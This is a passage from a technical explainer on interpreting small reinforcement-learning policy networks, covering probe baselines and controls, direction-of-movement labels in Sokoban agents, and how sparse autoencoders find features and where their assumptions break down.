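To check for overfitting, researchers often shuffle the labels randomly across activations and retrain the probe. If the retrained probe still does well on test data, something is wrong with the evaluation. This control can't test whether the original probe relied on input geometry, because shuffling breaks the link between target and observation as well as the link between target and activation. In the molecule study, probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.52, but A S and colleagues still needed an untrained network to test the role of input geometry.

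Control labels, which are arbitrary but consistent, can detect a probe that memorises, but they also miss a probe that succeeds on information the network was given. The coordinates in a random network help a probe predict real positions but are little help with arbitrary labels, so the probe does better on the real positions even though the network has learned nothing.

Shuffled targets can also provide a scale for a probe's error. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* reports this error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets. For systems such as a pole balanced on a cart, the error was 0–7% for positions in most conditions and 3–22% for velocities. Part of the difference comes from the input, since a single image shows position but finding velocity requires comparing several images. When two of the networks received one frame instead of three, their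 velocity error rose to about 130%, worse than with shuffled targets.

### Subtracting what position explains

This control addresses the endpoint confound directly. The researcher predicts the target from position alone and then asks how much of the remainder the activations explain:

(R²_full − R²_position) / (1 − R²_position)

In the second row of the table, this is (0.95 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0.5, the share of the displacement that the activations contain. A persistence baseline, which predicts that nothing will change, is a simple version of the same idea. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* uses one for its forecasts. In the worked example, persistence scores the full 0.9 if the average displacement is zero.

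A linear correction removes only what position explains linearly. If the agent tends to move towards the middle from both walls, but quickly near a wall and slowly elsewhere, some of this pattern remains after the correction, and a probe can recover it from position. On a grid, subtracting the average displacement at each square removes every effect of position alone. A probe can still predict the remainder from walls and visible goals, so the baseline has to include them.

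The correction can also remove too much. If a policy always takes the same action at a given square in a single maze with a fixed goal, its displacement depends only on its position. After subtraction, nothing remains to probe, even if the network computes the route. To separate route computation from position, the researcher needs different mazes or goals that lead to different moves from the same square.

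### Splitting data by episode or level

Neighbouring steps in an episode are nearly identical. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of steps to training and 20% to testing, about 96% of test steps will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set (1 − 0.2²). A probe with enough weights can then identify the episode and output the label it learned for it in training. This is especially easy when the target, such as the goal square, stays the same throughout the episode.

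*Understanding the limits of latent world models* therefore assigns complete episodes to either training or testing. Information can still leak if a training episode and a test episode use the same level, because they share walls and goals. Bush and colleagues used separate sets of levels, with 3,000 episodes for training their probes and 1,000 for testing. Shuffling the labels of individual steps does not reveal the leak, because it also destroys the similarity between neighbouring labels. Swapping whole label sequences between episodes would preserve that similarity, and a probe that still did well would have to be recognising episodes.

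Leakage can favour the baseline as well. In the molecule study, many molecules share a core structure, or scaffold. With a random split, a baseline of standard chemical descriptors reached an R² of 0.612 for drug-likeness, ahead of the trained network's 0.586. When the training and test sets shared no scaffolds, the baseline fell to 0.568, below the network's score, which barely changed. Even a careful split does not show that training the network mattered, because it measures how well the probe generalises, and a probe can generalise very well from information that an untrained network passes on from its input.

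### Information from the input can still matter

These baselines can be too strict. A policy that walks to a visible goal has to use the goal's position, but it doesn't need to turn that position into something a probe couldn't find in the observation. If we dismiss every feature that a baseline can match, we may lose some that matter most to behaviour.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that navigates mazes from images in which a piece of cheese marks the goal. The researchers visually inspected one layer about halfway through the network and found that 11 of its 128 channels track the cheese. Since the cheese is visible in the image, a baseline probe trained on the raw pixels would probably predict its position well too.

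Mini and colleagues then replaced the activations of those 11 channels with activations from a different maze and checked the network's most likely action at a square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the policy was using the copied position. The channels also seem to carry other information that affects the action, because the action sometimes changed even when the cheese position was the same. The 40% probably understates how much the position matters, because two cheese locations often require the same next step.

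Two probes can also score equally when the information is stored in different forms. A probe on the image may have to combine many pixels to locate the cheese, while a single channel in this network can mark its location. R² doesn't measure how many coordinates a probe uses. Limiting both probes to a few coordinates would show whether the network concentrates the information. An untrained convolutional channel might also respond to a distinctive colour, so attributing the concentration to training requires comparison with a randomly initialised network.

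## How do direction targets change what a probe tests?

If a probe predicts which way an agent will move instead of where it will be, the agent's current position can't inflate the score. The most detailed probing results on small policy networks use direction targets. But direction can be defined in several ways that test different things, and in some environments the direction is as easy to predict from the observation as the endpoint is.

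### Displacements, headings and labels on squares

Write p(t) for the agent's position at step t. Its displacement over k steps is

d = p(t + k) − p(t)

An agent that walks from (2, 3) to (4, 5) in four steps has a displacement of (2, 2). Dividing the displacement by its length gives the unit heading, (0.71, 0.71), which omits the distance. If the agent ends where it began, it has no heading, so the researcher must leave such moments out or assign them a separate class.

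A displacement or heading summarizes the agent's future movement as a single vector. Bush and colleagues instead give every square of the Sokoban board two labels. One is the direction in which the agent will next enter the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each label is up, down, left, right or never. Labels describe the direction of movement, so an agent that enters from the right gives the label "left". Naming the side instead would swap the names but leave every score unchanged.

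These labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researcher can only write them once the episode is over. A simple way is to start with "never" on every square and go backwards through the moves, writing each move's direction on the square it entered and replacing whatever was there. Suppose an agent in a corridor of three squares starts on A, moves right to B, right again to C, and then left to B:

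| Moment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | never | right | right |
| After the first move | never | left | right |
| After the second move | never | left | never |
| After the third move | never | never | never |

The labels record what the agent eventually did, so a probe can read the network's current plan correctly and still count as wrong. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which their probe first predicts a plausible route for the fourth box, but the agent later pushes the box another way. The labels also omit the order of events, so a map of box pushes doesn't show which box the agent pushes first or how it walks to that box.

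### The same errors on a different scale

If the activations encode the present position linearly, the best least-squares probes for endpoint and displacement make exactly the same errors. The endpoint is the present position plus the displacement, so a probe can convert a prediction of one into a prediction of the other by adding or subtracting that position.

R² still differs between the two targets because it depends on the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the target. In the earlier table's row for present position and half the displacement, the error variance is 0.5 for both targets, but R² is 0.95 for the endpoint and 0.5 for the displacement. A researcher who reports the error in squares or metres gains nothing by switching targets.

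Labeling squares with directions changes the test more, because the labels describe the route. Two different routes with the same start and end have the same total displacement but put arrows on different squares.

### Bush and colleagues' probing results

The probes took the cell state after the third pass of each step as input. Those for a single square had 160 weights, and those for a 3 × 3 patch had 1,440. The 3,000 training episodes supplied about 107,000 steps and the 1,000 test episodes about 26,000, with 64 labelled squares in each. Averaging the F1 scores of the five classes in Bush and colleagues' appendix gives these macro F1 scores:

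| Input to the probe | Agent entry, one square | Agent entry, 3 × 3 | Box push, one square | Box push, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The scores hardly varied across the five seeds used to train each probe. However, all the probes in the table read the same trained agent, so the seeds don't measure variation between agents.

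*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary for a wider audience by the paper's first author, compares the agent's probes with baselines of 0.2 and 0.25. These baselines come from probes on the observation of a single square, which could hardly have done better. That observation is seven numbers, exactly one of which is 1, so a probe on it can give only one fixed answer for each of the seven kinds of square. The F1 scores by class show that these probes predict "right" for some kinds of square and "never" for the rest, but don't predict "up", "down" or "left" for any.

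The squares where the baseline predicts "right" almost certainly contain boxes that are not yet on a target. An agent can only enter a box's square by pushing the box off in the same direction, so the agent and box labels are the same for those squares, and the baseline's "right" predictions are correct 27% of the time in both tasks. The baseline's precision and recall also imply that "never" is the correct label for roughly 80% of squares in the agent task and 90% in the box task.

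The patch baselines of 0.46 and 0.52 are a fairer comparison, and the agent's probes still score more than 0.4 higher. Bush and colleagues also tried patches of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 squares. The baseline again gained more from the extra squares than the agent's probes did.

Another of their experiments addresses input geometry more directly. They held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 passes of computation while the board stayed the same. The macro F1 of the one-square probes rose over those passes. The board supplied no new information, so the network's own computation must have made the labels easier to predict. Some of the early rise may have occurred because the network's memory is empty at the start of an episode. The probes were trained mostly on later moments, so they may fit the activations better once the memory has filled.

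### Other labels for the same squares

Bush and colleagues also tested simpler labels, which record only whether the agent will enter a square again or push a box off it again. Macro F1 rose slightly, partly because of how it is averaged. The "never" class is easy, with an F1 of 0.98 for agent entry at layer 2, and it makes up half of a two-class average but only a fifth of a five-class one. If the "again" class had an F1 of 0.82, the average for the four directions, macro F1 would rise from 0.86 to 0.90 with no improvement in detection. The small rise therefore supports their conclusion that the network represents the direction as well as the visit.

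They then reversed the labels, predicting the direction in which the agent will next leave a square and the direction in which a box will next arrive. With one-square probes, the original agent label did moderately better than its reverse, and the original box label did slightly better. The two agent labels contain nearly the same information one square apart, because leaving a square upwards means entering the square above it upwards. A probe on a 3 × 3 patch can get that information from the neighbouring square. The advantage with one-square probes therefore reflects where the network stores each direction.

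Probes did much worse at predicting labels indexed by time. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a whole layer, with 10,240 weights each, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only a little better than probes trained on the observation. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent does not plan by listing the actions it will take at successive steps.

That conclusion fits the evidence, but a low score was likely even for a network with a perfect map of its route. Finding the fifth action from such a map requires starting at the agent's square and following the arrows, each of which determines the next square to check. A linear probe cannot do this, and displacement over five steps also requires it. Displacement over the rest of the episode is easier because, if the agent enters each square at most once, its total horizontal displacement is the number of "right"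 squares minus the number of "left" squares, which a linear probe can compute from the whole board.

A label that works in one game can also fail in another. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign that the network represented the label for the agent's next entry into a square, but probes could predict a version limited to the next 16 steps. One likely reason is that the food comes back whenever the agent clears the maze. The agent will return to most squares eventually, so the unlimited label can depend on events hundreds of steps away. Because they found the 16-step label by trial and error, it would need confirmation on another trained agent.

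The choice of target also seems to have determined how far AI agents got with the same research question. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave six agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms internal plans. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without web access. Du and Chung then compared the agents' reports with 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' paper, which Chung co-authored.

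Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 findings, or 75.8%, and did best on those about probing. Removing two mechanisms that kept the agents on one line of research and made them reassess it lowered recovery to 57.9%. Other research systems, given the same materials, recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. Based on the research records, Du and Chung think these systems chose unsuitable probing targets early on, which held back all the work that depended on them. Bush and colleagues' 2025 paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, but memory alone doesn't explain the result well, because the weaker systems ran on the same models.

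### Scores on FAR.AI's network

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own Sokoban network. Each probe read all 192 numbers at one square while the agent played the hardest set of levels. Besides the two direction labels, they used a label that marks the box the agent will move next and another that marks the target it will fill next:

| Target | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push | 86.4 |
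| Direction of the agent's next move at the square | 72.3 |
| Next box | 74.2 |
| Next target | 54.3 |

The box-direction probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. That goes well beyond the agent's immediate moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues' 86.4 is not directly comparable with Bush and colleagues' 0.93, because the two groups calculated F1 differently. Taufeeque and colleagues pooled the classes, counting each combination of square and class as one yes-or-no case. If the pool included all five classes, every wrong answer would be one false positive and one false negative, and F1 would equal plain accuracy. An accuracy of 86.4% would probably be worse than always answering "never", so the pool presumably contains only the four movements. Leaving "never" out of Bush and colleagues' averages lowers their layer 2 scores from 0.93 to 0.92 for boxes and from 0.86 to 0.82 for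 the agent. Even then, the two groups' scores come from different levels and networks.

The four scores in the table also can't be compared with one another, because F1 depends on how common the positive class is. Consider a probe that detects 90% of positive squares and wrongly marks 2% of negative ones. If 10% of squares are positive, its precision is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.018) = 0.83 and its F1 is 0.87. If only 1% are positive, as with the next box and the next target, its precision falls to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0198) = 0.31 and its F1 to 0.46, although its error rates are the same.

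A simple rule puts the 54.3 for the next target in perspective. Suppose a probe marks every empty target. If m targets are empty on average, it marks m squares per step and one of them is right, so

F1 = 2/(1 + m)

This is 57% for m = 2.5, the average value of m if the agent spends equal time on each of the four boxes, and 50% for m = 3. The probe's score is between these two values, so it might reflect little more than which targets are empty, and that is visible on the board. The same rule applied to boxes would score well below the 74.2 for the next box.

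Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the box-direction test on two other networks, using medium-difficulty levels. A smaller DRC network, with one layer and one pass per step, scored 72.3%. A ResNet, a convolutional network without memory, scored 84.5% when the probe read all its layers together, but no single layer exceeded 63.9%. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan. If so, the full plan appears only when the probe adds the parts together, and the 84.5% does not show that the ResNet combines them in the same way.

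### Decoding the movements of a foraging agent

The Sokoban labels suit networks whose activations form a grid, but displacement is a more natural target for an ordinary recurrent network. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators on a 96 × 96 grid. The agents saw only 9 × 11 squares at a time. For each number of steps into the past or future, a separate ridge regression used the 512-unit recurrent state to predict the agent's displacement, with 2 × 512 weights and two constants. The researchers trained the regressions on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the last 25%. The typical error stayed below a baseline derived from the agent's average displacement up to 50–100 steps into both the past and the future.

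They interpret this as a capacity for memory and planning over long horizons, but their own control experiment favours a simpler explanation. The decoders seem to rely on position information that an extra training objective had put into the recurrent state. This objective required the network to output its current position relative to its starting point. When they removed it, decoding fell to chance at all horizons, while the agent's movement patterns hardly changed.

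The present position can predict future movement without any plan, because an agent far to the east of the arena has more room to go west. Let the positions at the two times have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. Assuming that the agent stays put gives a mean squared error of 2σ²(1 − ρ), while the best linear prediction from the present position gives σ²(1 − ρ²). The ratio of the second to the first is

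(1 + ρ)/2

which is below 1 unless the positions are perfectly correlated. For ρ = 0.5, the typical error is 13% smaller. If the average-displacement baseline amounts to assuming that the agent stays put, a decoder that knows only the present position will beat it.

The paper describes the target in one place as the displacement from the present position and in another as the position relative to the start. The difference hardly matters for this network, because its state contains the present position, so decoders trained on the two targets would make nearly the same errors. A decoder trained on the true present position alone would be a better baseline than average displacement.

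### A visible goal in an open room

Return to the agent that walks to a visible goal in a room without obstacles. If p is its position, g is the goal and the agent always arrives, its displacement over the rest of the episode is

d = g − p

Both g and p are part of the observation, so a linear probe on the raw observation predicts the displacement with an R² of 1. This target therefore still has the confound that direction targets were meant to remove. A probe on the miniature network from the beginning scores equally well because the network's neurons encode exactly this displacement, yet the network computes each step from the current displacement and has no representation of a route.

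Using the heading instead of the displacement lowers the baseline only a little. The unit heading, (g − p)/|g − p|, is a nonlinear function of the displacement g − p because of the division. If the two coordinates of the displacement are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, the best linear prediction of the heading from the displacement still has an R² of π/4, or about 0.79.

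With direction targets, the agent's position no longer contributes to a probe's score, but the goal's position still does. A probe can distinguish a planned route from the direction to the goal only if the agent makes detours or the goal is out of sight. Even hiding the goal is not enough if the agent saw it earlier, because the agent can compute g − p, the goal's position minus its own, from memory.

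### A small board with a wall

In the following board, # marks a wall, a dot marks open floor, A marks the agent and G marks the goal. One of the squares T and B is open, and the other is a wall.

```
#  .  T  .  #
A  .  #  .  G
#  .  B  .  #
```

If T is open, the shortest route is right, up, right, right, down, right. If B is open, "up" and "down" change places. The displacement from the start, written as squares to the right and squares up, is then:

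| Steps ahead | T open | B open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| 4 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| 5 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 6 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

Only the displacements over two, three and four steps distinguish the routes. A probe for the next step or for the final displacement would get a perfect score on a network that represents nothing about the detour.

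Even with a wall added, a linear probe on the observation still gets an R² of 1, because the observation includes which gap is open, and the vertical displacement over two steps is +1 for one gap and −1 for the other. For the test to be fair, the correct move has to depend on a combination of facts.

One way to arrange this is to extend the board to the left of the agent with a mirror image, so that the agent stands in the middle and the goal can be at either end. Let b be +1 if the goal is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. Let a be +1 if the right-hand wall has its gap at the top and the left-hand wall has its gap at the bottom, and −1 if the gaps are reversed. The agent's first move depends only on b, and its second move is up if ab = 1 and down if ab = −1. When the four combinations are equally common, a linear probe on the observation gets an R² of 0 for the vertical displacement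 over two steps, for the same reason it could not detect "same side" earlier.

If a probe does well on this target using activations recorded before the first move, the network has combined the goal's side with the gap's position one step before it needs the result. An untrained copy is still necessary for comparison, because random ReLU layers can make such a product partly readable.

On the same board, a label on a single square is a much weaker test. The agent enters the square above its first step to the right only if a = 1 and b = 1. A linear classifier with access to the whole observation could label this square perfectly by adding a and b and applying a threshold, and it could label every other square perfectly too. A one-square baseline would fail, so the researcher might credit the network with a route that a linear classifier could work out from the board. Labels in real Sokoban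 levels are harder to predict because the levels vary in far more ways, but only a whole-board baseline could rule out the possibility that a linear classifier can predict them.

### The next move and the edge of the board

A probe for the next action is uninformative near the output of any policy network that ends in a linear step. The network computes its action scores as weighted sums of its last hidden layer and, once trained, takes the action with the highest score. A linear classifier with the same weights predicts that action perfectly. The next action is also easy to decode earlier in FAR.AI's network. Taufeeque and colleagues' probes on single squares of the recurrent core predicted whether the next move would be down, left or right with F1 scores between 85% and 92%.

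Short displacements inherit this problem because agents tend to walk in straight lines. Suppose an agent repeats its previous move with probability q and otherwise turns left or right with equal probability. Given the next move, the expected displacement over k steps is that move multiplied by

1 + q + q² + … + q^(k−1)

For q = 0.8, the next move alone explains 70% of the variance in displacement over four steps, 37% over ten and 17% over twenty. A good score at a short horizon may therefore reflect only the action the network is about to take. A researcher can check this by training a baseline probe on the network's action scores and measuring how much adding the rest of the activations improves the prediction.

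Walls also create a correlation between direction and position. For example, an agent placed at random on a row of eight squares might move left or right with equal probability, except at the ends, where it can only move inwards. Without any information about a plan, a linear probe that predicts the agent's next move from its column alone gets an R² of 0.15, and a table of the average move on each square gets 0.25.

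The same effect applies to labels on squares. On Bush and colleagues' board, the agent can never enter a square in the leftmost column by moving right, and 28 of the 64 squares lie on an edge. The network can distinguish squares by location because the pooled summary that each layer receives includes a separately learned constant for every square. The one-square baseline lacks this information. Predicting the most common label at each location would show how much of the score comes from location.

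## How does a sparse autoencoder find features without a list of targets?

A researcher who probes for directions of movement still has to think of each label before training a probe on it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each vector will represent one feature, and they work out what that feature is after training.

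### Collecting activations

The researcher first runs the trained policy with its weights frozen and saves the activations of one layer. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for a small transformer that sorts shapes into buckets according to a hidden rule, saving 256 numbers each time the policy was about to choose a coordinate or a bucket. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (2025), which studies a policy for the travelling-salesman problem, analyses activations instead of weights because weights are the same for every input.

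The researcher also has to decide what counts as one data point. Taufeeque and colleagues used a single square of the Sokoban board, described by the 32 output numbers of one layer. As with single-square probes, every time step supplies 100 data points, and each latent produces a 10 × 10 map of where it is active. If they had used the whole layer, each data point would have had 3,200 numbers. With 16 latents per number, the autoencoder would have had about 328 million weights, about 255 times the policy's parameter count. It would probably also have needed a separate latent to represent a box at each square. However, an autoencoder trained on single squares can't find a pattern spanning several squares unless the network stores some trace of it at one of them.

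Preprocessing can also remove information. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which studied language models, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average of its coordinates from each activation and scaled the result to length 1. In the miniature network from the beginning, this would make h = (3, 0, 0, 0) and h = (1, 0, 0, 0) identical, so the distance to the goal would be lost before training began.

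### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be one activation with n coordinates. The autoencoder has m latents, and m/n is its expansion factor. The encoder computes the strength of each latent:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

The decoder adds up the latents' vectors in those proportions:

x̂ = b_pre + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here b_pre is a learned offset, and b_enc holds one constant per latent. Each dᵢ is a vector of length 1 that gives the activation direction of one latent, and together these vectors form the dictionary. The ReLU ensures that strengths are never negative.

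Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder together so that x̂ comes close to x while few latents are active. The L1 form of the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but a tiny change in the weights almost never changes that number, so gradient descent would get no guidance from it. Barez and colleagues explain why the dictionary vectors need a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every vector to compensate.

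The L1 penalty makes strengths too low, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose b_pre is zero and x is a single dictionary vector at strength a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at

z = a − λ/2

so every strength is too low by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 disappears.

The TopK form avoids shrinkage. It keeps the k largest encoder outputs, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty:

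z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)), L = ‖x − x̂‖²

For Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues tried values of k from 4 to 16 and expansion factors of 16, 32 and 64, which give 512 to 2,048 latents for 32 coordinates. TopK uses the same number of latents for an empty floor square as for a square with a box on it. Batch TopK, a variant, sets a total for a whole batch of data points, so complicated squares can use more latents.

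Tan and colleagues used the L1 form and added a third term, which rewards the autoencoder when a linear layer can predict the policy's action scores from z. This should help the dictionary keep information that matters for behaviour. However, latents related to actions are then partly a product of the training objective, so finding them is weaker evidence than it would be with a plain SAE.

### Explained variance and dead latents

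Explained variance is R² applied to whole vectors:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. Taufeeque and colleagues kept autoencoders that explained more than 90% of the variance and whose latents looked interpretable on inspection.

A reconstruction score of 90% is less impressive for a small layer than for a large one. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k, the number of active latents, approaches the number of coordinates in the activation. The Sokoban autoencoder uses k = 16 for an activation with 32 coordinates. Small environments also make memorisation easy. A policy without memory, in one maze with 25 open squares and a fixed goal, produces only 25 different activations. An autoencoder with 25 latents, one active at a time, could reconstruct them all perfectly without showing us anything about how the network represents the maze.

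A sparse autoencoder can also miss an important feature and still have high explained variance. If a feature has strength 1 on 1% of data points and is absent from the rest, its variance is about 0.01. When the total variance is 1, leaving the feature out lowers explained variance by only about one percentage point, even if the policy depends on it.

A stricter check is to replace the activations with their reconstructions and see how the network performs. Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and an autoencoder of 16 million latents. Using the reconstructions avoided 98.2% of the drop in performance caused by setting the activations to zero. But the model's prediction loss still rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. For a policy, the equivalent check is whether it still solves its levels.

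Some latents, called dead latents, never or almost never turn on. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had been inactive for 10 million tokens (pieces of text). Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by starting the encoder with the decoder's weights and adding a loss that trains dead latents to rebuild what the others miss.

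The number of latents counted as dead depends on how long one waits for them to fire. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on artificial data, some supposedly dead latents still fired occasionally. In Sokoban, 10 million data points come from only 100,000 time steps, so a latent for a rare situation could look dead because few of the sampled levels contain that situation.

### Three latents in two dimensions

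The purpose of a sparse autoencoder is to undo superposition. According to Elhage and colleagues, the best way to store three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The vectors are 120° apart, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose the dictionary already contains them, both offsets are zero, and the encoder uses the dictionary vectors as its weights, as it does at the start of Gao and colleagues' training. The strength of latent i is then relu(dᵢ·x).

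For x = 2d₂, the three dot products are −1, 2 and −1. The ReLU removes the negative values, so only latent 2 turns on, at the correct strength. For x = d₁ + d₂, they are:

d₁·x = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

d₂·x = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5

d₃·x = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1

The right latents turn on, but at half the correct strength, because each feature lowers the other's reading. This interference makes the reconstruction half as long as x. The dictionary is perfect here, so the error comes entirely from the encoder.

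Training can change the encoder. Suppose it multiplies the weights by 2/3 and sets every entry of b_enc to 2/3:

| Input | Correct strengths | Untuned encoder | Tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₂ | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| d₁ + d₂ | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| d₁ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

The tuned encoder gets the first two inputs right, but for d₁ it turns on all three latents when only one feature is present. The reconstruction is still perfect because the three vectors add up to zero, so the extra 0.33 of each cancels out. The correct answer therefore has a lower loss only because of the sparsity penalty.

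No choice of encoder weights works for every input. Let x₁ and x₂ be the coordinates of x. The correct strength for latent 1 is x₁ + 0.58x₂ when features 1 and 2 are present, but x₁ − 0.58x₂ when features 1 and 3 are present. Latent 1 has only one set of weights, so it can't compute both.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version of this result for layers with more features than coordinates, where at least two features can be active together. The amortisation gap is the difference between the feature strengths the encoder computes and the best sparse ones. A slower method keeps the dictionary but searches for the best strengths separately for each activation. This takes a lot of compute for a large language model, but a small policy has short activations and a small dictionary, so the search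 would often be practical.

The difficulty disappears if only one of the three features can be present at a time. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a toy model in which the features for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while those for heads and tails lie along a separate axis. A policy's possible next moves also exclude one another, so a network could store them in a similar way and the encoder could still separate them.

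### Where a small policy may not fit the assumptions

The method assumes that an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions (the linear representation hypothesis) and that few features are present at once. The second assumption matters because too many features together can be impossible to tell apart from none. In the triangle, if all three features are present at strength 1, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

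A small policy may also have fewer features than coordinates. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) justifies its autoencoder by arguing that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates. That is plausible for the policy it studies, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, but less so for an agent on a small grid. Neurons that respond to more than one feature don't settle whether features outnumber coordinates. In an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons' axes, so each neuron responds to both.

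When a sparse autoencoder has more latents than there are features, the sparsity penalty encourages it to learn combinations of features. In the miniature network, a goal three squares to the right and three squares up gives h = (3, 0, 3, 0). Separate latents for "right" and "up" would have a total strength of 6. A single latent for "up and to the right", with a direction halfway between the two, would need a strength of only 4.24, so adding it to the dictionary lowers the penalty. But this layer of the network never combines the two offsets, so the autoencoder would have computed the combined feature itself, as a flexible probe can.

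Some quantities, such as an agent's position, are always present, which conflicts with the assumption of sparsity. If one activation direction encodes the agent's column, the latent for that direction is active almost all the time. The L1 penalty counts it at almost every step, and TopK gives it one of the k places. If the network encodes columns relative to the middle of the board, the autoencoder needs two latents, one for each half, because strengths can't be negative. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that useful concepts in board games, such as a knight fork in chess, aren't necessarily rare.

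Using single squares as data points makes some of these quantities sparse, because the agent occupies only one of the 100 Sokoban squares and the boxes occupy four. Information that the network spreads over the whole board is still not sparse. FAR.AI's network represents its next move on most of the squares at once, so if the four moves are equally common, "the next move is up" is present in nearly a quarter of the data points.

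Continuous quantities cause a different problem, because the autoencoder may split one variable into many local latents. Take the heading again, stored as (cos θ, sin θ). Four latents, one for each compass direction, can rebuild every heading exactly. But if m latents are evenly spaced around the circle and each heading uses the two nearest, the average L1 penalty is λ times

tan(π/m) / (π/m)

This factor is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. Adding latents keeps lowering the penalty even though four already capture all the information.

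Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on such a circle and found that the larger ones divided it into small arcs, which reduced the loss slightly. They worry that this uses up latents that could represent rarer features. The autoencoders did not divide the shape this way when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. If the same holds in policies, an autoencoder is more likely to divide a heading of fixed length than a displacement, whose length varies.

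In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on mixtures of known curved shapes. When about four latents were active per data point, a small group of latents captured each shape. When more were active, the autoencoder spread a shape over many redundant latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest searching for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. A single linear probe for an agent's column could summarise what a dozen such latents each represent in part.

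An autoencoder can only separate things that vary separately in its data. If every episode uses one maze with the goal by the right-hand wall, "near the goal" and "near the right-hand wall" always occur together, and one latent can cover both. A million data points from a thousand levels contain only a thousand wall layouts. A skilled policy also makes few mistakes, so its episodes contain few examples of boxes stuck in corners. Starting episodes from unusual positions would help, as long as the researcher reports it, because the dictionary depends on which situations the data include.

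### Input geometry enters the dictionary

An autoencoder solves two of the problems with probes. It can find the offset between agent and goal even if nobody thought to look for it. It also has no endpoint label to predict, so it can't get a high score by predicting the endpoint from the current position. But training rewards it for rebuilding whatever varies in the activations, including information the network merely copied from the observation.

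Suppose a layer has two coordinates, the agent's current column and its upcoming displacement, with variances of 9 and 1 as in the earlier example. Latents that reconstruct only the column explain 90% of the variance, while latents that reconstruct only the displacement explain 10%. If the autoencoder has too few active latents for both, its reconstruction error is lower when it keeps the column and drops the displacement. The order would reverse if the network stored displacement on a large enough scale, because explained variance depends on how large each signal is inside the network, regardless of its origin or use.

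In practice, dictionaries contain some latents that reflect surface properties of the input and others that detect things the input doesn't state directly. The loss has no term that favours the second kind. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on language models that predict the moves of chess and Othello games. Many of the latents reflected surface properties, such as a particular token in the list of moves, while others detected a knight on a particular square or a pinned piece.

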